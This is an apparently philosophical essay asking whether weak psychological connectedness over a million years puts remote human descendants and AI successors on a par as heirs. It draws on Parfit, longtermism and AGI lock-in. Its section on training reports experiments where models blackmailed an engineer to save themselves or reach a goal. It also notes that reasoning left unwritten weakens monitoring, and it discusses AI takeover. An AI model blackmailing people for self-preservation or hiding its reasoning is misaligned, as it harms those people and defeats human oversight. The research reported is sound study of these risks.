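# Remote human descendants and AI successors: does fading psychological connectedness put them on a par?

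## The argument and the ideas it uses

The levelling argument concerns two beings that might exist around the year 1,000,000. One is a human, a remote biological descendant of people living today. The other is an AI successor, an artificial agent that has come to hold the place in the world that human descendants would otherwise have held. The human would probably carry none of our memories, pursue none of our aims and hold few of our distinctive beliefs. The same lack of ties seems a natural reason to deny that the AI successor is our heir, a being whose existence and success we have reason to hope for. Anyone who still regards the human as an heir therefore needs some other reason to exclude the AI successor.

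The remote descendants in the argument would live a million years from now, which is a long time even by the standards of people who think about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, put recorded history at 5,000 years and estimate that humanity has over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as the typical mammalian species. The descendants might belong to a different species from ours, but this does not matter for the argument as long as they descend from people alive now.

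No single author has set out the full argument, and it has no settled name. Its central idea, that the psychological ties within a life come in degrees and fade, is Derek Parfit's. The comparison with machines comes from the debate over AI succession. Robin Hanson, for instance, argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants will be "unaligned" with us even without AI. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay that opposes replacing humanity with AI, feels no more attached to a civilisation of humans 10,000 years from now than to one of posthuman AI, and expects neither to be closer to the commenter's present values.

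In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli describes a difficulty for writers on existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss). These writers often allow that a new species descended from ours could still be "us", but they also want to exclude dangerous AI systems. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who does not intend his focus on humanity to exclude the value of "successors to Homo sapiens". Sauchelli challenges these writers to find a conception of "us" that includes the descendants but excludes the AI systems. If the levelling argument is right, psychological ties cannot separate the two over a million years, although they look like a promising way to do so.

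### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit, a British philosopher, developed the relevant ideas in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) while asking what makes someone the same person over time. John Locke had proposed memory as the test. Taken strictly, this test implies that no one can forget having done something, but Parfit remarks that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning. He revised the test to allow overlapping chains of memories, and added other kinds of link.

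A direct psychological link holds between an experience and a later memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. It also holds when a belief, desire or other psychological feature persists. **Psychological connectedness** consists of these direct links, and it comes in degrees. A person today might have several thousand links to a person yesterday, or only one.

Parfit does not think anyone can say precisely how many links are enough to make two people the same person, but he offers a threshold. Connectedness is **strong** when the number of links over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. **Psychological continuity** consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

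Continuity and strong connectedness behave differently over long periods. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Continuity is transitive as long as the chains run the same way in time, because joining two chains makes a longer one. Strong connectedness is not transitive, since Parfit was strongly connected to himself a day earlier, and that earlier self was strongly connected to himself the day before, yet Parfit had few memories of what he was doing twenty years earlier.

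Suppose, for illustration, that about 1,000 links normally hold from one day to the next, so the threshold for strong connectedness is 500. Suppose also that ten of the links to a particular Monday lapse every day. After fifty days 500 remain, which is just enough. On the fifty-first day the connection is no longer strong, and after a hundred days no links remain. But each day still has 990 links to the day before, so the chain never breaks. Continuity can therefore hold between two days that share no direct links.

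We can't expect the links to disappear completely, though, since nearly everyone shares some things with nearly everyone else. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, and points out that a late member of the line would still inherit general abilities from the first, such as speaking or swimming. He therefore singles out **distinctive** connections, which carry something particular to the earlier person. The same restriction has to apply to remote descendants, since being able to count or fearing a fall hardly ties them to us in particular.

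Parfit's criterion of identity has three versions, which differ in what may cause a psychological link. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the continued existence of a brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all. Parfit preferred the two wider versions. He compared links with abnormal causes to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate visual experiences. He thought this was just as good as seeing, even if someone refuses to call it that.

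This choice matters for AI successors because whatever they inherited from us would reach them through recorded data and engineering instead of birth and upbringing. A defender of the narrow version could dismiss all such links for that reason alone. The wider versions count the links for whatever psychological content they carry. That makes the comparison fairer, because the definition doesn't decide the result in advance.

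*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal to prepare artificial successors in case humanity dies out, considers whether AI systems might be psychologically continuous with particular human beings, who would thereby survive. The commentary treats this possibility as coherent if memories, beliefs and desires can be defined purely by their function, without reference to what they feel like, and it acknowledges that this assumption is controversial. The levelling argument starts from the premise that we would have little psychological connection to either remote human descendants or AI successors, so it does not require such continuity.

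### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Remote descendants will have almost no connectedness to us.
2. AI successors will have no less connectedness to us than remote descendants, or the difference will be negligible.
3. Weak connectedness does not disqualify remote descendants as heirs.
4. So weak connectedness does not specially disqualify AI successors.

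Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts, which we could in principle check by waiting. Step 3 is a moral claim. Getting from step 3 to step 4 also requires an unstated principle that the same relation, holding to the same degree, matters equally whichever being stands in it. A critic might reject this principle by arguing that a lack of shared memories is harmless among kin but alienating among strangers. That may be right, but then kinship explains the difference, and the critic should defend the importance of kinship directly instead of appealing to the missing memories.

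The word "specially" in step 4 also matters. If someone rejects step 3 and decides that beings with almost no connectedness to us have no claim to be our heirs, steps 1 and 2 still put the two candidates in the same position, though both now fail. Step 3 adds the welcome part of the result, that the shared weakness rules out neither of them.

An objector can also appeal to continuity. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts extremely gradual change, in which generations endorse and grow out of one another, but rejects a sudden replacement. This objection is about the chain of generations, so the levelling argument, which is about direct links between the two ends, does not answer it.

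Step 4 removes only one objection to AI successors, so it does not support the stronger conclusion that they are as good as human ones. An AI successor might feel nothing, or might want things that no human could see the point of, and either defect would matter more than its lack of connectedness to us.

The most similar published argument attaches conditions for this sort of reason. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of Homo sapiens by another kind of entity, including artificial intelligence, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She adds in a footnote that even a takeover by AI without sentience might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. Her reasoning rests on how well the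 future goes for whoever lives in it, not on connectedness, so it neither supports nor depends on steps 1 and 2.

The other stronger conclusion is that humanity may hand over control. *Alignment and succession* separates two views that are often held together, though someone could accept either without the other. The first, which it calls "control successionism", is that human judgement should not steer the future. The second, "experiential successionism", is that a universe with AIs and no organic life could have moral worth, perhaps more than a human one.

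Step 4 establishes neither. It concerns who might be a fitting heir in the very distant future, but a handover would affect people who have their own lives and plans and may not agree to it. Similarly, the founders of a charity may be content for strangers to run it in a hundred years, but that doesn't give anyone permission to take it over now.

### From persons to generations

Parfit was writing about persons, and the extension to generations came later. But in an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, he observed that the survival of a nation just involves continuities such as those of a people and a political system. When these weaken, as they did in the Norman Conquest, it may be unclear whether the nation survives, yet once we know how they weakened there is nothing left to find out. He also compared a person's successive selves to successive generations, and said that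 if we can inherit our parents' commitments, a later self can inherit an earlier one's.

In both cases, however, Parfit used what we already believe about groups to help us understand persons. The levelling argument reasons from persons to groups. Parfit also warned that a similarity in form between two relations never forces us to treat them as morally equivalent, because we can always point to a difference in their content. This warning applies equally to the levelling argument.

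*Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethical theory for humans and AI that takes the idea much further. In this theory, an agent aims to maximise the sum, across all entities, of its connectedness to each entity multiplied by that entity's wellbeing. Taken at face value, the formula gives zero weight to the wellbeing of any being, human or machine, with zero connectedness to the agent. Someone who accepted it could grant steps 1 and 2 but would have trouble with step 3.

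The argument does not require humanity's memories and aims to belong to a single mind. Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of you, me and the others, with no further social object beyond them, and links between generations can likewise be links between individuals. For example, a teacher passes a conviction to a pupil, or a granddaughter finishes the house her grandfather meant to build. A later generation's connectedness to an earlier one is then the average number of such links per member of the later generation. The total number would be a worse measure, because a population could become more connected to us just by growing.

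This uses "direct" more loosely than Parfit does. When he redescribes his own death, he expects that people will later have memories about his life, and that his thoughts and advice may influence their thinking. He counts these relations as less direct than the ones his death will break. By that strict standard, even our children have almost no connectedness to us, and since nobody rejects a child for lacking the parent's memories, step 3 would look obvious.

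The looser standard, which also counts beliefs and aims passed from one person to another, is a harder and more useful test for the argument. It covers what people seem to fear losing when they imagine a world without human heirs. It also allows for a difference between human descendants and AI successors, because the humans might inherit more of our aims than the machines would, or fewer.

**Pure time discounting**, which bears on whether distance of this kind should affect our concern, means giving a benefit or harm less weight solely because it happens later. MacAskill (2019), in *Longtermism*, describes a rate of 1.5 per cent a year as typical among economists. At that rate, a harm a thousand years away would count for about a three-millionth as much as the same harm today.

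MacAskill informally defines **longtermism** as the view that one of the main moral priorities today is to make the long-term future go better. He takes it to be incompatible with pure time discounting but to allow people to favour their own children, or others with whom they have a special relationship. A critic of the levelling argument could try to use that permission by presenting a preference for human descendants as based on another special relationship.

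The argument can be tested in the order of its steps. The first question is how far connectedness fades over a million years, because step 1 would fail if much of it survived. Step 2 requires comparing the human and AI lines at the same date, since a machine built next century and a human born in the year 1,000,000 would differ in when they exist as well as in kind. Step 3 depends on what connectedness gives us reason to do, which is worth asking only after the first two steps have been tested. The answer can be checked against Parfit's rejection of discounting and the longtermist concern for distant people. Objections to AI successors that do not fade with time come last, because they could succeed even if every step of the argument holds.

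## Estimating how much connectedness is left after a million years

Parfit never estimated how closely connected we will be to people a million years from now, but he described several kinds of imaginary people whose psychological links fade while their lives or family lines go on. These cases show what step 1 predicts about our descendants. They don't show how fast the links fade, so the prediction also needs evidence from things people actually hand down, such as stories and words.

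### Lives and nations that outlast their links

Parfit's people who reproduce by dividing all descend from a woman called Eve. When one of them divides, the two new people start out fully connected to her. They have quasi-memories of her life, which are like memories except that the experiences may have been someone else's, and they can carry out her intentions. Tertia carries out some of Eve's intentions, Sexta carries out some of Tertia's, and the chain continues to Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person in the tree. Each person in the chain can quasi-remember most of her immediate predecessor's life, so Quinquagesima is psychologically continuous with Eve. But memories weaken, new ambitions replace fulfilled ones, and characters gradually change. Parfit assumes that nothing distinctive of Eve is left by Quinquagesima's time.

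He bases this assumption on these people being otherwise like us, but he does not say how long the fading takes. The names suggest that he had a short line in mind. If they number the people row by row, as the sequence Eve, Tertia, Sexta suggests, only five divisions separate Quinquagesima from Eve. At 25 years to a generation, 40,000 generations separate us from our descendants a million years from now. Human generations also start with less connectedness, because a newborn remembers nothing of its parents' lives.

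Connectedness can fade this way even without reproduction. Parfit also imagined people whose bodies last for ever but whose direct and distinctive psychological links hold only over limited periods, such as 500 years. If one of them mentions having explored the Himalayas, listeners cannot assume that the speaker remembers the trip, or still has the character and plans of the person who went. Parfit suggested that these people should use "I" only for the parts of their lives to which they are most strongly connected when they speak. A million years is 2,000 times as long as one of these 500-year periods.

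The philosopher David Lewis used the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years, to make a similar point. In Lewis's version the links reach back only 137 years, so at 900 Methuselah has none to himself at 700. Lewis thought that a person could last no longer than connectedness does. As *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains, he accepted that a human body living beyond that limit would embody a different person later on. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, remarked that links very seldom weaken so far in actual lives, which is why Lewis needed Methuselah. An ordinary life ends before the fading is complete, whereas a line of generations can go on for long enough. (Whether the continuity that remains is worth caring about is a matter for step 3.)

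Parfit compared talk of successive selves to the way we divide a nation's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. He thought the defect of such talk was that it suits only cases with sharp breaks. When the connections weaken gradually, we have to speak directly about their degree. A million years of human descent would presumably include both sudden breaks, such as conquests and collapses, and slow drift. Gradual weakening is easier to calculate, though, and gives a first estimate.

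### What later generations could inherit from us

Only the looser standard of connectedness, which counts what one person passes on to another, leaves much to estimate. Someone who reads Samuel Pepys's diary learns that he buried his Parmesan cheese to save it from the Great Fire of London in 1666. This gives the reader a link to Pepys, though a much weaker one than Pepys's own memory of the digging. Projects can also connect generations. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248, work stopped for about three centuries, and later builders finished it in 1880, partly from a medieval drawing. Families, schools and religions also pass down beliefs and values.

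However, much of what we pass on will not be distinctive. Remote descendants will presumably avoid pain and care for their children, as people did long before our time. Some learned beliefs are not distinctive either. If people in the year 1,000,000 believe that the Earth orbits the Sun, the evidence will probably explain their belief better than anything about us. A reasonable test is whether they would have had the belief or aim even if people alive today had been quite different. They could work out the solar system for themselves, but they could hardly come to revere a particular twenty-first-century teacher independently.

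The control of fire is a harder case. Earlier humans discovered it before our species existed, and each generation has learned it from the one before, so it is a real inheritance. But it does not tie us to any particular people, because nearly everyone since has had it too. The things that last longest are often things everyone needs, so they stop being distinctive of anyone. The same could happen to our own most useful discoveries.

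This definition doesn't by itself make step 1 true, because something can last without being inevitable or universal. A creed or a constitution could survive for a million years among some of our descendants, and the definition leaves open whether any will.

### A half-life for inherited links

Let C(t) be the share of distinctive links to us that remains after t years. The starting point is the generation that comes directly after ours, whose links count as 1, and the share is an average over the members of each later generation. A simple formula for the fading is then:

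C(t) = F + (1 − F) × 2^(−t/h)

Here F is the share of links that never fade, and h is the half-life of the rest, the time in which half of them fade. If F is zero and h is 1,000 years, half of the links are left after 1,000 years and a quarter after 2,000. By the year 1,000,000, the number of links will have halved almost a thousand times. The table shows what is left after a full million years for several half-lives.

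| Half-life in years (h) | Halvings in a million years | Share of the fading links left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10^-301 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10^-30 |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 0.001 |
| 150,000 | 6.7 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Step 1 needs a threshold for "almost no connectedness". One per cent of the original links is arbitrary but adequate. If no links are permanent, step 1 then holds as long as their half-life is below about 150,000 years. With a half-life that long, each generation would lose only about one link in 8,700, and it is hard to imagine any family or school teaching with that reliability.

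When the half-life h is short, its exact value hardly matters. Even if each of us could pass on a billion links, effectively none would be left whether the surviving share were 10^-30 or 10^-301. The value of F matters much more. If five per cent of the links never fade, C(t) never falls below five per cent, however quickly the others fade, and step 1 is false by the chosen threshold.

The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that links between generations fade at a constant rate. It also leaves out two things that would help a critic of step 1. First, some links last longer than others. Suppose 98 per cent of them have a half-life of 1,000 years and the other two per cent have a half-life of a million. After a million years, one per cent of the original links would be left, all from the durable two per cent, even though the typical link would have vanished long before.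 Second, links can come back after they lapse, as one did when the builders at Cologne took up the old design.

Recorded history is too short to rule out a minority of durable links. If links had a half-life of a million years, only about 0.3 per cent of them would be lost over 5,000 years, which no historian could distinguish from no loss at all. We can therefore use measured rates to learn about ordinary links, but not to establish that F is zero.

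### How fast memory, words and stories fade

Public attention to particular works fades within decades. Among physics papers with equal numbers of citations so far, the rate of new citations drops steeply at first and then more slowly. The same two-phase curve fits patents, as well as songs, films and athletes' biographies when attention is measured by present-day plays or page views. A plausible explanation is that early attention comes mostly from conversation, which soon dies down, while later attention comes from records. On this account, music stays in conversation for about 5.6 years and athletes' biographies for 20 to 30.

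These figures do not give a half-life for the formula, because the later phase is slower and the data cover less than a century. But even a slow decline is fast compared with a million years. If a work lost only 0.5 per cent of its remaining attention each year, the half-life would be about 140 years. Attention also differs from memory because it can return after it has lapsed. A recording of a song that nobody has played since 1960 may still exist, and someone could play it tomorrow.

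Basic vocabulary lasts longer. In the 1950s the American linguist Morris Swadesh took lists of everyday meanings, such as "water" and "hand", and compared the words for them at different dates in languages with long written records. He estimated that a language keeps about 86 per cent of the words on a hundred-item list over a thousand years. At that rate, the half-life is roughly 4,600 years, and the share left after a million years would be about 10^-65.

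Later linguists rejected the idea of a fixed rate. Icelandic, for example, has changed much less than Norwegian, although both descend from Old Norse. Some words also last far longer than others, and the word for "two" is still recognisably the same in languages that separated many thousands of years ago. People can also replace a word and keep what it stood for, as English speakers kept dogs after "dog" replaced "hound" as the general word. Vocabulary loss is therefore only a rough guide to whether beliefs and aims survive, but it does make our records harder to read.

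The longest-lasting oral memories that have been claimed come from Australia. Scholars have generally thought that memories of particular events or people last no more than 500 to 800 years by word of mouth, because by then embellishment has buried the original content. Nunn and Reid (2016), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, challenged this limit with stories from 21 places around the coast, all describing a time when land now under the sea was dry. In one, Spencer Gulf in South Australia was marshy country until a giant kangaroo cut a trench with a magic bone and the sea broke through.

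For each place, Nunn and Reid worked out how much lower the sea must have been for the story to be true. They used a reconstruction of past sea levels to find when the water last stood at that height. The Spencer Gulf story would require a sea 22 to 50 metres lower than today's, which gives an age of 9,330 to 12,460 years. Two of the 21 places had recent ages, and the others had ages from about 7,250 to 13,000 years.

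Nunn and Reid acknowledge that nobody can prove the stories are that old. Port Phillip Bay, beside Melbourne, may have dried out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, so the stories about it could be much younger than the method suggests. People might also have invented a flood to explain the shape of a coast. Nunn and Reid think this unlikely, partly because similar stories come from almost every part of the coastline, and they know of none in which the sea falls and exposes land.

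A few very old stories, even if the dates are right, are compatible with a short half-life. With a half-life of 1,000 years, about one story in a thousand would last 10,000 years, and we hear only the ones that survived. Even with a half-life of 13,000 years, about the age of the oldest story, the share left after a million years would be only about 10^-23.

The way the stories lasted is more of a problem for step 1 than their age. Aboriginal storytellers care greatly about telling a story properly and about who has the authority to tell it. In some communities today, a man teaches his children the stories of his country, and particular relatives are responsible for judging whether his son knows them properly. Three generations are involved, so one person's mistake has a good chance of being noticed. Nunn and Reid are cautious about projecting present customs into the distant past, but they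 suggest that a system like this could explain unusually accurate transmission. If so, the half-life of a tradition depends partly on how carefully people pass it on, and future people might do so more carefully.

For one per cent of our distinctive beliefs and aims to last a million years, they would need a half-life of about 150,000 years. The oldest known fossils of Homo sapiens, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. If what was distinctive in the beliefs and aims of the people who lived there had the same half-life, a quarter of it would survive today, yet nobody can point to a single example. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because those people left no writing and we could hold one of their beliefs without knowing where it came from. Still, it suggests that a half-life of 150,000 years would be new in human history.

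### Archives, long lives and lock-in

All these rates come from societies that copied imperfectly and often had no way to check a copy against the original. A critic of step 1 can argue that future societies will do better, most simply by keeping better archives. A durable archive could hold our diaries, films and scientific papers for as long as someone maintained it. But a record connects two people only when one of them takes in what the other left. Hand stencils have lasted on cave walls for tens of thousands of years, and we still do not know what they meant to their makers.

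Remote descendants would also have a great deal of history to study. If one of them lived for eighty years and spent that entire life studying the 10,000 centuries from ours to theirs, with equal time for each, our century would get less than three days. They might find our time unusually interesting and give it more, and a few specialists could know us very well. But the average descendant would probably know little about us, however complete the archive was.

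Very long lives would reduce the number of times one generation has to teach the next. Suppose each handover preserves 99 per cent of the links. After 40,000 handovers, the share left is about 10^-175. If a generation lasted 1,000 years, there would be only 1,000 handovers, and about 0.004 per cent of the links would remain, which is far more but still well below one per cent. This estimate also assumes that people keep their links throughout their lives, but Methuselah shows that a long life need not include a long memory. Long lives would threaten step 1 only if people also had much better ways of preserving what they remember and care about.

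Artificial intelligence might supply these. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The report uses AGI to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in is an event after which the range of likely outcomes for some important feature of the future is much narrower. For example, an institution might adopt a set of values from our time and hold the world to them from then on.

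The argument begins with how values could be stored. A written constitution is short and open to interpretation, whereas an AI system trained on a set of values, or a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, could judge situations that the founders never considered. Digital error correction could keep such a system intact. If each stored bit (a single 0 or 1) had a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, a single copy of a bit would have a half-life of about 690,000 years. With three copies, compared every year and corrected to match the majority, an error would survive only if two copies flipped in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, which raises the half-life to around 230 billion years. Real systems could use more copies in more places.

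This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently and that someone keeps repairing them. A worldwide catastrophe such as a war, or an intentional act such as deleting them, could destroy all the copies at once. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this risk and therefore describes a hypothetical institution with unrivalled economic and military power, which uses loyal AI systems to watch for threats and rebuilds from distant copies after a disaster. The remaining dangers would include powerful alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

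Stored values also have to keep guiding decisions. An AI system that keeps learning might gradually change its values, as people do. Forethought suggests that when the institution faces a difficult choice, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell that copy only what it needs to know. It could brief several copies differently and let them discuss the answer, or take a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds. In the extreme case, it could forbid any philosophical reasoning that might change its values, or stop technological progress altogether.

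If this is right, F could be well above zero. Word lists and oral traditions would be only weak evidence against this, because they come from societies without the technology. But the argument is mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. It depends on a way to give AI systems the intended goals, which the report says we do not yet have. The case for an institution lasting millions of years also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, and the report concedes that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could not later change. However, the report also suggests that stability might arise without much deliberate effort if technology stopped advancing, people stopped dying of old age and anyone could cheaply align AI systems with any goal.

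Locked-in values would not necessarily connect us to our remote descendants, either. An AI system might enforce a ban on certain weapons for a million years while the humans it protected had no idea why the ban existed. The system would then be linked to us, but the humans would only live with the effects of that link. Later people might also have reached the same values without us. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the possibility that institutions willing to do philosophy would end up behaving in much the same way whatever their starting points. Our descendants would then have values like ours, but that similarity would not be a distinctive connection to us.

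Lasting influence doesn't amount to connectedness either. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disputes the idea that only human extinction has predictable effects on the very distant future. Preventing a disaster that would have killed everyone would have such effects, since our remote descendants would exist because of us. But they might never have heard of us and might share none of our aims.

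A real exception is still possible. An institution could teach every child the creed of its twenty-first-century founders and check the teaching against the original for a million years. The children would still lack our memories and most of our projects, but they would hold one of our central convictions because we held it. In a simple count of links, that conviction would be one item among thousands, though it might matter more than all the rest. In such a future, step 1 could be false even if C(t) stayed below one per cent.

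Step 1 is therefore well supported if people keep handing things down roughly as they always have. In that case we don't need a precise half-life, because every measured rate of loss is far too fast to leave one per cent of our links after a million years. Step 1 is much less secure if some institution is able and willing to preserve our values, and we can't estimate how likely that is from past measurements. Step 2 should keep the condition that people hand things down roughly as before, especially since the same methods of preservation could also keep the values of AI successors from changing.

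## Comparing the human and AI lines at the same date

A language model (an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text) from the 2030s could summarise Pepys's diary and explain the jokes in last week's newspapers, whereas a human born in the year 1,000,000 would probably never have heard of anyone alive today. The model would seem the better heir mainly because it is about a million years closer to us. Comparing our grandchildren with machines from the year 1,000,000 would unfairly favour the human line for the same reason.

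According to Step 2, AI successors will be no less psychologically connected to us than remote descendants will be, or only negligibly less. To test this, we have to compare the human and AI lines at the same date, which requires distinguishing four cases.

| | Within the next few decades | Around the year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Strong links, since we raise and teach them and many will remember us | Almost none, if people hand things down as they always have |
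| AI systems | Many links through human writing and training, but people dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or aims | Almost none, unless someone preserves particular systems or values |

Step 2 is about the right-hand column, but all the evidence comes from the left-hand column because nobody can study the AI systems of the remote future. That evidence can show roughly where each line starts, and it gives some hints about how fast each one fades.

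### What today's models inherit from us

Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which gives it our languages, a huge number of facts and many of our habits of reasoning. They then train it further to act as a helpful assistant with certain values. On the wider versions of Parfit's criterion, links of this kind count as psychological connections.

Some of this inheritance, such as a model's grasp of arithmetic, hardly ties it to us, because any competent reasoner would have it. More distinctive knowledge does tie it to us, such as the fact that Pepys buried a cheese, or English, with its many idioms that nobody would invent independently. If we counted only this distinctive knowledge, a model might already have more links to us than any of our grandchildren will, because no person could read as much.

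Aims are harder to count. An AI agent that spends a day finishing a program someone else designed is in a sense carrying out that person's intention, but so is a hired builder who finishes a stranger's house. A granddaughter who finishes her grandfather's house has made his aim her own, and she would carry on even if nobody paid her or told her to. People disagree about whether today's models have aims in that sense, or really believe anything. Models also lack the first-hand acquaintance that our children have with us; their information about a family Christmas, for example, comes only from other people's accounts.

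In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect AI motives to be less alien than some writers fear. Natural selection favoured animals that left many offspring, but the animals had no concept of reproductive fitness, so they could not aim at it directly. Language models do learn human concepts such as goodness, and later training can draw on those concepts when it shapes their motives. Carlsmith does not claim to know how alien the motives will be, and a model could have a concept without ever being motivated by it.

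*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave models various value profiles and then a standard questionnaire about values. In human answers, some values tend to go together and others to conflict, in a pattern that psychologists draw as a circle. All the models reproduced this pattern, and their answers correlated highly with human ones. The models have evidently learned how human values fit together, but they could answer this way without holding those values themselves.

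### Whether models share our values

When models answer without an assigned profile, their values look less human. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They put 150,000 queries to each model and scored models and people on the same ten scales, covering values such as tradition, security and achievement. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

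Models varied a lot in how far they were from the average human profile. Two people are on average 0.527 apart on these scales. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was not much further than that from the average human profile, at 0.608, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 away. The most capable models also tended to cluster around an idealised set of values, probably because their developers' training rewards similar answers.

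Results like these depend partly on how researchers ask the questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the same survey in three languages and five countries. He found that the apparent similarity between models and people changed with the method, such as whether a model had to reason before answering, and that it could be overstated or understated. Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect of random variation by repeating their questions many times, but they too found that asking for reasoning first changed the models' answers.

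Even a perfect survey would measure resemblance, which is different from connectedness. Today's models can have distinctive links to us even where their values fall outside the human range, because they would have given different answers if people had written different books or their developers had chosen different principles. But the more training distorts human values, the less of them the models inherit.

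Some people who work closely with AI models think highly of the models' values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want. He thought the choice would be close and that he would probably pick Claude, though he remains very worried about future systems. He was choosing whose values to trust, and a person can trust a stranger's values more than a cousin's.

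### How well training passes values on

The values that developers try to instil are the most deliberate part of the inheritance. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways of instilling them in some of Anthropic's older models. The tests gave an AI a fictional dilemma in which it could reach its goal or save itself by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

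However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training that looked less relevant carried over better. Training a model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas improved its behaviour both on the test and on a broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

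Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Part of the character Anthropic trained seems to have belonged to a role that the model could stop playing. People also behave differently in different roles, but few behave much worse just because they are called by a different name.

Newer models still have this problem. Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers learn less about a model's motives by reading what it writes.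 The AI line therefore starts with much of our knowledge, but it is uncertain how far it shares our values.

### Hanson's argument that human descendants would be unaligned too

The human line may not start as far ahead as it seems. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued in 2023 from three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
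3. Past trends and the best current theories suggest that global rates of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

He concludes that, even without AI, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They would be "unaligned" with us, AI researchers' term for systems whose goals differ from their makers' goals. If this happened soon enough, some of us would still be alive and in conflict with our more powerful descendants.

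Under the half-life formula, if distinctive links now have a half-life of 1,000 years, change fifty times as fast would cut the half-life to 20 years, and only an eighth of the links would remain after 60 years. Connectedness would then be weak for human descendants in the near future as well as the remote future.

The conclusion depends most on the third assumption, which is the least certain. Culture might also fail to keep pace with the economy. Average income worldwide has risen more than tenfold since 1800, yet Christianity and Islam have kept their scriptures and many of their practices. Parents would still need about twenty years to raise a child, however fast the economy grew.

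Hanson's argument supports step 1 more than step 2, because a human line that fades quickly could still retain more connectedness than an AI line that fades faster. To compare the two lines, Hanson also needs a claim about AI. Carlsmith reconstructs his wider case in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. In this reconstruction, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson rejects both claims and concludes that the greater fear of AIs must be a bias in favour of one's own group, which he calls "othering" the AIs.

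The comparison depends on whether people who worry about AI are wrong. Hanson, who calls AIs our "mind children", argues partly that they will be more like us than the worriers expect, since developers will design them to fill roles that humans fill now, and the laws and social pressure that restrain us will also restrain them. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he adds that the organisations that make AIs, and the customers who use them, will roughly choose the AIs' values and test them in unusual situations.

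Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI could fit into the human economy without having values much like ours, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power. The Anthropic experiments support his first point, since a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation and still behave badly in others. They also offer some support for Hanson, because the training in giving ethical advice did carry over to situations that looked quite different.

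Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than the worriers expect. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the ancient Greeks would object to our values if they thought about them carefully. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have welcomed its abolition if someone had explained why it was wrong. Hanson can't rely on stories like this, because he attributes most changes in values to competition and accident rather than to reasoning.

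Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about the facts, and that human values would drift until our descendants resembled "paperclippers", imaginary agents that care only about making paperclips. Their world would be worthless by our standards. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human values as well as AI values. It would be odd to accept worthless AI values just because human values were going the same way.

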